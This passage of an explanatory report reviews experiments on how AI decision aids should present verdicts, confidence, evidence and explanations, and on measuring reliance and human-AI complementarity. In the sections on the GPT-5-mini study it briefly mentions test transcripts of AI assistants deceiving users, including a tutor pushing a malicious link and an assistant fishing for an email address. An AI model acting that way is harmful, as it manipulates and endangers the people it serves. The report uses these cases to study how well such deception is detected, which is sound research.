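# How AI Decision Aids Should Present What They Know: Experiments on Verdicts, Confidence, Evidence and Explanations

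## What an AI can show, and how experiments tell whether it helps

A decision aid is a system that informs or advises a person who then makes the final decision. Doctors use them to screen for breast cancer, banks to decide on loans, and some judges to set bail. The usual argument for leaving the decision to a person is that people can catch the machine's errors. Whether they can depends heavily on what they see. A designer can have the same AI give its answer, state its confidence as a percentage, add reasons, or show the underlying material without an answer. Researchers, mostly in human-computer interaction, run experiments to learn which of these helps people decide correctly more often.

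### One AI output, shown four ways

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a fact-checking AI they built at Google DeepMind to assess whether a sentence is accurate. The AI splits the sentence into its factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, writes some reasoning on each claim and then gives a rating. The paper's typical example is the AI's output on the sentence that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

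The shortest thing an AI can show is its verdict, meaning its answer to the question. Here the verdict is "Accurate". A verdict on what the person should do, such as "operate" or "refuse the loan", is a recommendation.

The screen can also show how confident the AI is in its verdict, here "high (95%)". To get this number, the team ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, threw out the runs with a faulty format and took the majority rating as the verdict. Confidence is the share of the remaining runs that agree with the majority. The number is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and this system was fairly well calibrated.

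The explanation is a few lines long. Adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg, so strawberries count as a good source.

The last part is the evidence, which consists of three quotations copied word for word from web pages, with links. One is from a research article on berries, one from a page of advice about vitamins and one from the US Department of Agriculture's food database. Evidence exists apart from the AI's reasoning, so it can include facts that the explanation leaves out. The berry article puts the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, but the explanation uses only the database's figure of 58.8 mg. The verdict probably still holds, but a person who reads just the explanation never learns that the sources differ. The AI still influences the evidence because it chooses the quotations, and Jain and colleagues warned their participants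 that a quotation could be insufficient or irrelevant.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between explanations in the form of highlights (which mark the words that most influenced the AI's answer), written reasons, and step-by-step reasoning. Any kind of explanation can read well and persuade people while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it represents that process accurately.

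Written reasons can also explain either the AI's verdict or its certainty. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people claims to check, including one that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever generating the energy used to build it. The AI's verdict on this claim was "False", with 31% certainty. Some participants read reasons for the verdict, which were that the claim distorts a quotation and that a turbine on a good site can generate the energy used to build it in three years or less. Others read reasons for the certainty score, which listed the passages that had raised or lowered it. A control group read only a sentence giving the verdict and the score. All participants could open the evidence.

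Warren and colleagues computed that 31% from the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It is an odd number to show people because it doesn't translate into a chance of being right. If it did, 31% on a true-or-false question would make the opposite verdict the better bet. Numbers labelled "certainty" on two different screens can therefore measure different things.

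### The standard experiment

To test whether any of these displays helps, researchers need a ground truth for each case, which is the answer they count as correct when scoring decisions. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority judgment became the ground truth. Sometimes the answer is known from how the cases were created. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, drawn from a public collection in which paid online workers had written the fakes.

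*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper on how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral questions, points out that such questions may have no single correct answer. When they don't, "more accurate" has no clear meaning, so this kind of scoring doesn't work well and the experiments described here tell us little.

Next, the researchers randomly assign people to different forms of advice. If participants chose their own display, the careful ones might all choose the evidence, and their good results would reflect the people more than the display. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with 80 online workers, compared a language model's explanations with passages retrieved by a search engine. Jain and colleagues divided the display more finely. They tested eight selections from their AI's output, from search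 results alone to the full output, and a ninth display that put two outputs side by side, one arguing for "Accurate" and one for "Inaccurate". Each participant in this round saw only one form.

A tenth group worked without the AI. Without such a group, an experiment can show that one display works better than another, but not whether either leaves people better off than working alone. Warren and colleagues had no such group. In their early trials, people read the evidence and more or less ignored the AI, so the team replaced the usual question of whether the claim was true with a choice between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Their results therefore bear on when people rely on an AI, not on how often they would have judged the claims correctly.

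Researchers must also decide when participants answer. In a one-step experiment, participants see the case and the advice together and answer once. In a two-step experiment, they answer first, then see the advice and may change their answer. The two-step form lets researchers see which answers the advice changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used the two-step form.

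Two-step experiments may, however, understate how much people would follow the same advice at work. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that people may cling to an answer they have already given, and that in much real work nobody writes down an independent judgment before seeing the AI's output.

### Good and bad reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI's advice rather than overriding it. It is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and overrides wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) found across a series of experiments that misjudging the AI's competence can lead to overreliance, while misjudging one's own can lead to underreliance.

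The definitions are less simple to apply in a two-step experiment, where each case has a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table uses Raees and Papangelis's names and adds the cases that Schemmer and colleagues count.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Usual name | Counted by Schemmer and colleagues? |
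|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | yes |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | yes |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | yes |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | yes |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | no |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | no |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | no |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | no |

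The most problematic row is the one where the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. The usual definition calls this overreliance, even though the person had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Schemmer and colleagues think it matters, both ethically and statistically, whether an AI led someone to abandon a right answer or confirmed a wrong one. They exclude all cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because those cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI.

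What remains gives two measures. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice:

RAIR = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice:

RSR = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

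Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

In the hotel-review experiment, 200 people each judged 16 reviews in two steps. In the second step, one group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had moved the AI towards "fake" or "genuine". RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. RSR was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI whether or not it was right, since that would have lowered RSR. The conclusion is plausible, but each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real drop of several points in RSR could have gone undetected.

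Other experiments show why one measure isn't enough, because either measure alone would have made the result look like a plain success or a plain failure. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people took up right advice more often (a higher RAIR) when explanations showed similar examples than when they highlighted features, but kept their own right answers less often (a lower RSR) than with no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image-classification experiment with 126 people, found the reverse when explanations came with confidence scores, with people keeping their own right answers more often and taking up right advice less often.

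In one-step experiments, people don't give an answer before seeing the AI's output, so researchers need another way to account for those who would have erred anyway. Jain and colleagues say people overrelied on the AI only if, on the cases it gets wrong, people with the aid do worse than people without it. This works for group averages but doesn't show which individuals the AI misled.

### From reliance to accuracy

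Reliance matters because of what it does to the final decisions, and a short formula connects the two. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let *R* be the person's accuracy on those cases, with the aid, and *W* the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Out of 100 cases the AI is right on 100*p*, and the person gets a fraction *R* of them right. The AI is wrong on the other 100(1 − *p*), and the person gets a fraction *W* of those right. Adding the two and dividing by 100 gives

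team accuracy = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*

Jain and colleagues showed people search results and evidence on the sentences their AI was least sure about. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. People judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Weighting these two scores by how often the AI was right and wrong gives 73.3%, the overall accuracy the team reports.

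The formula is most useful when one display has a higher *R* and the other has a higher *W*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persuasive display, form A, has *R* = 0.90 and *W* = 0.30, while a more reserved one, form B, has *R* = 0.85 and *W* = 0.45. People using B do slightly worse than people using A when the AI is right, but much better when it is wrong.

| Share of cases the AI gets right | Form A | Form B |
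|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78% | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 77% |
| *p* = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 66% | 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 69% |

So A is better with the more accurate AI, and B is better with the less accurate one. The two displays tie at *p* = 0.75, where A's 5-point advantage on the three quarters of cases the AI gets right cancels B's 15-point advantage on the quarter it gets wrong. Two labs could test the same pair of displays, one with an AI that is right 80% of the time and the other with an AI that is right 60% of the time, and publish opposite recommendations without either making a mistake.

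This also shows why it is useful to report *R* and *W* separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, and it would probably shrink with an AI that errs more often.

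In the invented example, form A scores higher at *p* = 0.8, with 78%, but the AI working alone would score 80%, so involving the person lowers accuracy. At *p* = 0.6 both forms beat the AI's 60%. The person improves on the AI only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they spoil, or in symbols (1 − *p*)*W* > *p*(1 − *R*).

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also sets this standard. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that studies often show people doing better with an AI than without one, but don't check whether the AI alone would have done better still.

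They trace the potential for complementarity to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the AI has only the scan. Or the two may have the same information but differ in how well they can use it.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the AI's top two answers on questions where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. That meets the definition of complementarity, but the gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, and catching the AI's errors contributed little.

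Once *R* and *W* are measured, the formula can predict results for another AI only if both values stay the same, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will. The AI in the hotel-review experiment, for example, scores 86% on reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half, to get enough errors to study.

One can roughly estimate *R* and *W* for the group without highlights. People's first answers were right 55.5% of the time. Suppose that rate was the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and that nobody dropped an answer the AI agreed with. Then *R* is the share of first answers that were right plus the share that were wrong but corrected, 0.555 + 0.445 × 0.296, or about 0.69. *W* is the share that were right and that people kept, 0.555 × 0.719, or about 0.40. At *p* = 0.5 this gives an accuracy of 54%, close to the 53.9%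 the team measured.

With *p* = 0.86, the same formula gives a team accuracy of about 65%, far below the AI's own 86%. People would probably do better than that, because participants who met an AI that was right on six reviews out of seven would likely come to follow it more, which would raise *R* and lower *W*. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people quickly overrelied on very accurate aids and underrelied on poor ones. The cases that a stronger AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. All of this assumes that the people and cases in the test resemble the real ones, which many test designs fail to ensure.

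### Why agreement and trust don't measure success

Counting how often people follow an aid's advice is a simpler way to judge it, but doesn't show whether they were right to follow it. Raees and Papangelis found eight experiments that report the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, and eight that report how often people switch their answer after seeing its advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much accuracy can vary when a person's rate of agreement with an AI stays the same. Suppose an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven and overrides three. If the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are correct. If the person overrides three right ones, they follow four right and three wrong recommendations, so only four decisions are correct. Agreement is 70% in both cases, but accuracy can range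 from 40% to 100%.

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows 70% of its advice but can't tell good advice from bad should expect to be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Such a person can match the AI by always following it, but can never expect to beat it. A display therefore has to improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Some researchers measure this ability directly using signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a signal from noise.

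Accuracy alone can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the advice of a 70%-accurate AI and make the right decision half the time. They then consider two changes to the display, each of which raises people's accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, and override every error. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, including every error, and override only correct advice.

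In the formula, the cautious group has an *R* of 43% and a *W* of 100%, while the compliant group has an *R* of 86% and a *W* of zero. The two groups tied at 60% only because of how accurate the AI happened to be. If the AI were right 90% of the time and *R* and *W* stayed the same, the cautious group would fall to 49% and the compliant group would rise to 77%.

The agreement rate can still show that people are overriding an AI too often. To beat an AI that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, people must follow more than 40% of its advice. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, they must follow more than 80%. Below those levels, overrides will introduce more errors than they correct. Above them, the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether people do better than the AI. It is more informative to compare how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Participants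 in the study by Warren and colleagues used the AI's prediction 55% of the time, an average of 73% when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

Trust is an even less direct measure of what a designer wants to know than agreement is. It is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. People can follow advice they don't trust, for instance because they have no time to check it, and they can trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice. For such reasons, Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Even if trust perfectly predicted reliance, it would have the same problem as agreement, since people who trust an AI more may simply follow it more, including when it is wrong.

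The data on whether people who trust an AI more also follow it more are inconsistent. Warren and colleagues report a moderate positive correlation of 0.425 across all participants, but negative correlations within each of their three groups. The groups followed the AI about equally often, so the two results can hardly both be right. The 0.425 figure is best not relied on until someone resolves the conflicting signs.

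The hotel-review experiment gives a cleaner comparison. When participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they corrected their answer 30% of the time without highlights and 39% with them. This improvement did not show up in their trust ratings, which averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale without highlights and 4.40 with them.

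## Do people with AI advice beat the better of the two?

On average, people decide more accurately with AI advice than without it, but less accurately than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. The main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. Its authors searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many tested several displays or used several measures, so they gave 370 results in total.

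The team uses "augmentation" for cases where a person and an AI together beat the person alone, and "synergy", which means the same as complementarity, for cases where they beat either one alone. To compare tasks scored in different units, the team converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call a *g* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

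| Experiments | Combination compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | better of the two | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | better of the two | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | better of the two | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

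The first two rows describe the same experiments, so reporting only the first comparison would make the average aid look like a success. The first figure is probably also too high. The preprint version, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), checked whether less precise experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. It found this pattern for gains over the unaided person but not for the comparison with the better of the person and the AI.

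Neither average is a good guide to how a particular aid will perform. Almost 98% of the variation in the second comparison reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the type of task explains some of it. In decision tasks people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks let people and AI divide the work naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

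### Who is better at the task

The last two rows of the table show that combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better than people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
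| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases in each task, so people had the same number to correct. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. In the review task, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, a net loss of 4 per 100 cases.

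Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the bird result may have a simpler cause. People who are good at identifying birds will know the right answer for many of the images the AI gets wrong, so they can reject its advice without knowing when the AI is unreliable.

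### Explanations and confidence

Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether human-AI combinations did better when the AI explained its verdict or stated its confidence. They found no significant difference on average for either, and they suggest that researchers give both less attention. This is limited evidence, because the analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways. Explanations and confidence statements could also help in some settings and harm in others, leaving an average effect near zero.

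Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found signs of that when they reanalysed the same 74 studies. Only 10 of the studies had any condition with outcome feedback, in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

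When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a *g* of −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, *g* was +0.30, but this estimate came from only 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues think people can use explanations well once they have learned which ones accompany correct answers.

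None of the 74 studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else about the studies could have produced the difference, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Feedback is also hard to provide outside the laboratory. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the original null result as proof that explanations are useless.

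### A newer model

The meta-analysis covers older AI systems, since its search window closed about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Roughly 85% of its results come from decision tasks. When the AI alone was better than people at a task, people with AI advice were less accurate than the AI alone, and newer models beat people at more tasks. The average of −0.23 may therefore understate the loss with a present-day aid on a decision task, unless its designers have found a better way to present the advice.

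Xu and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, fact searches, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. They dropped one source because the AI got 98.3% of its questions right, which left almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their methods and 952 to test them. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of several online workers.

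The team first tried selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. People answer without seeing the AI's output, and a rule then picks either their answer or the AI's. The best rules, which also used people's confidence, scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone (four more correct answers out of 952). The team had based the number of questions on the larger gain that Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking, from 87.7% to 89.3%, so the experiment had almost no chance of distinguishing a 0.4-point gain from luck.

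The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so people could rarely have helped. The rules couldn't identify most of those questions, and chose the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of all questions. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence didn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the AI was more confident in the right one only about half the time.

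### Showing people the AI's top two answers

Xu and colleagues also tested the top-two display, with a short explanation for each suggested answer. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, the display raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Their lead over the AI amounts to two answers out of 366, which is practically a tie.

| | Unaided | With the top two answers |
|---|---|---|
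| AI's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The first row accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The gain in the second row could easily be due to chance. Participants adopted one of the AI's two suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right. They still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong, even though they knew, or could have guessed, that the questions were hard. When the main answer was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, and those who rejected both were right 28.9% of the time.

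Xu and colleagues read through the questions and found that suggestions helped most where they made checking easier. For example, a suggested answer to a question about a long story gives the reader something specific to look for. On tedious questions, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical expression, people seemed to use the suggestion as a shortcut and skip the work that would have exposed an error in it. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

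### Giving people parts of the question

On the same questions, Xu and colleagues tried subtask delegation, which required people to answer only the parts of a question that the AI was unsure about. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. Participants had to answer the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could override its answers to the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

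The paper's introduction describes this as an improvement over unaided people, but its detailed results show a small decline, from 28.4% to 26.3%. Results differed widely by type of question. In the fact searches, many of which require chaining several facts together, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with delegation, against 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone. People could look up each missing fact separately. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. The two groups contained only 20 and 12 questions, respectively, so the exact percentages mean little.

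Delegation produced wrong answers to all 17 deception questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On the other questions, the majority answer was right 34% of the time with delegation and 32% without, so delegation made little difference. Part of the apparent success also came from the AI rather than from people. On the long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, the same as the AI's own score, and the AI had passed almost none of the subtasks to participants.

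### How catchable errors cap the gain

The gain over the AI is the share of cases in which people correct its errors minus the share in which they spoil its right answers. In the symbols used earlier,

gain over the AI = (1 − *p*)*W* − *p*(1 − *R*)

The gain can't be larger than the first term, and it reaches that size only if people never spoil anything.

In the test by Xu and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 31.1% of the questions. Unaided people answered between a quarter and a third of those correctly, or 8.9% of all questions. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would therefore have scored about 78%. If people had been as accurate on the AI's errors as they were overall, the rule would have scored about 84%. The questions the AI got wrong were often hard for people too, which removed almost half of the possible gain over the AI alone.

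The AI is wrong more often on low-confidence questions, but its errors there aren't necessarily easier to catch. It was wrong on 76 of the 122 such questions (62%), and the majority of unaided people were right on 19 of those 76. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the AI or the majority had it would have scored 53.3%, while the best threshold rule scored 41.8%.

People with AI advice have more room to beat the better of the two when people and AI make different mistakes. In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed, and the AI missed, that an assistant was steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links that people took for educational resources. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people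 and AI models beat both medical professionals and AI systems alone, because their different errors cancelled out.

Pooling separate diagnoses differs from giving advice. Errors cancel out best when people and AI judge independently, and a person who has seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistake. But advice, unlike pooling, can help people find an error they would have missed alone, which raises *W* and with it the ceiling. The top-two display did little of this, but unaided accuracy doesn't set a fixed limit on what a better display could do.

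The more accurate the AI is, the less people can improve on it, even if they catch the same share of its errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time and people catch half of its errors, they gain at most 2.5 percentage points over the AI alone. They lose that gain if they also change one in 38 of its right answers to wrong ones.

In medicine, AI can now be much more accurate than people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in which its diagnostic system and physicians worked through simulated cases, asking for information and ordering tests as they went. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The study compared the AI with individual physicians and did not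 test how well they do with its advice.

Such a gap leaves physicians little room to improve on the AI. Suppose they would correctly diagnose 36% of the hard cases that the AI misses, which is generous, since those cases are probably harder for them too. They could then add at most 6 percentage points to the AI's 83%, and they would lose that gain by overriding about 7% of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. To beat the AI, physicians who normally get about two thirds of hard cases wrong would have to accept nearly all of its correct diagnoses, often against their own first impression, and still recognise the few cases in which they knew better. Perhaps a display could make that possible, but a verdict alone gives them little information for deciding when to override the AI.

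### Which baseline to use

Whether an aid counts as a success thus depends on the standard of comparison. If people are better than the AI, as with the birds, the two standards are the same, because the person is the better of the two. The standards differ only when the AI is better, and then people with the aid can easily do better than people alone without beating the AI alone.

When a person has to make the decision anyway, the right standard is whether they do better with AI advice than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues mention legal, ethical and safety reasons for requiring a person to decide, as well as cases where the AI's goals don't match human values. If the law requires a judge to set bail, for example, researchers need to find out which display helps the judge most. They should still report the AI's own score, because it shows how much accuracy is lost by having a person decide.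 In the fake-review experiment, the loss was 4 points.

If the AI could make the decision by itself, people with AI advice need to beat the AI alone as well as unaided people. An organisation that keeps people in such a process pays for their time and may get worse decisions. This standard also applies when the organisation keeps them to catch the AI's errors. The review judges surely caught some, but they made the results worse overall.

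Accuracy is not always the right measure, though. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the preprint that in settings such as radiology, a rare error can be extremely harmful, so a person who prevents a few of them may be worth having even if average accuracy falls. In an invented example, an AI reading 1,000 scans misses 4 cancers and raises 6 false alarms, while a radiologist using the AI misses 2 and raises 14. The radiologist makes 16 errors to the AI's 10, but if a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm falls from 86 units to 54. The right comparison is still with the AI alone, but on harm instead of accuracy.

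The unaided baseline should also let people use the resources they normally have. Physicians in the Microsoft study scored 36% with their reference works but, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports, only 22% without them. An experiment that took those works away would overstate an aid's benefit by 14 points. The "unaided" participants of Xu and colleagues could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so their score is a fairly demanding baseline.

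The benefit of an aid also depends on whether the alternative is one person or several. The top-two display improved individual accuracy by almost 10 points, but asking several people achieved much of the same gain without it. When Xu and colleagues took the majority answer on each question, the score was 35.2% without the display and 38.5% with it, a difference of four questions out of 122.

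## Giving a verdict or a recommendation

The simplest decision aid shows only the AI's verdict. The verdict takes a second to read, and a person who always accepts it is right as often as the AI is. Someone who knows much less than the AI can therefore become much more accurate with almost no effort.

The drawback of a bare verdict is that it doesn't show how likely it is to be right. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases overall, but on 95% of an easy half and 65% of a hard half. A person who is right on 75% of the hard half should follow the AI on the easy cases and their own judgement on the hard ones, and would then be right on 85% overall. With bare verdicts, they often can't tell which half a case belongs to, so they may do no better than the AI's 80%.

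A bare verdict is also hard to combine with one's own opinion. Suppose a person thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and the AI's verdict is "true". The person should now be about 74% sure if the AI is right on 65% of such claims, and about 97% sure if it is right on 95% of them. (Both figures assume that the AI is equally accurate on true and false claims and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the person.) *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with an AI that advised whether people were over or under 21, concludes that people who get advice in words from an opaque algorithm may not treat it as a signal of known strength.

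### Naming skin conditions

A randomised trial published in *JAMA Dermatology* in April 2026 shows how much the accuracy of an AI's answers carries over to the people who read them. *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (Practical Dermatology, 2026) reports that 2,345 Americans made 11,725 evaluations of skin conditions from photographs and short medical histories. The cases came from 127 real patients, according to Lutton's *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (2026), and participants imagined that each condition was their own.

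One group used whatever tools they normally would, such as web search. A second group saw an AI's predictions, and a third saw predictions from a panel of dermatologists in the same format. Both sets of predictions listed three to seven possible conditions, with pictures and descriptions, so participants still had to choose among them.

| | Web search and similar tools | AI's list | Dermatologists' list |
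|---|---|---|---|
| Named a condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Named a correct condition | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Named a wrong condition (the difference) | about 33% | about 39% | about 26% |

The AI's list nearly tripled the share of correct names, and replacing it with a better list on the same screen added another 13 percentage points. People with the AI's list gave more wrong names than people who searched the web, because they were more willing to name a condition. Nearly two thirds of evaluations in the third group ended without a correct name, even though every condition on the screen came from dermatologists. The trial compared the aid with web search, so it doesn't show whether another way of presenting the same predictions would have worked better.

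### How a verdict changes the evidence people require

Accuracy counts all mistakes together, but a display can also change which mistakes people make. Signal detection theory measures this separately. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows a suspect. The hit rate, *H*, is how often a person answers "yes" when the right answer is yes, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is how often they answer "yes" when the right answer is no. From these come two measures:

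sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *Z*(50%) = 0, *Z*(84%) is about 1 and *Z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and it is zero for someone who guesses. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence a person requires before saying yes, so a stricter person has a higher *c*.

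Here are two invented people who each judge 100 photographs, 50 of which really show the suspect.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | −½(1 + 0) = −0.5 | 8 misses, 25 false alarms |
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −½(0 − 1) = 0.5 | 25 misses, 8 false alarms |

Both are right 67% of the time and have the same sensitivity, but the lenient one flags three times as many innocent people as the other.

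Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare five displays. Their 290 British participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Misleading words made the task harder. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for 70% of them to be right. Each participant did ten trials with feedback and then ten without.

Of the five groups, a control group had no AI. Three groups saw the AI's yes-or-no answer: one saw it alone, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group explored the evidence without an AI answer. Benk and Miller call the AI's answer a recommendation, but in this report's terms it is a verdict because it proposes no action.

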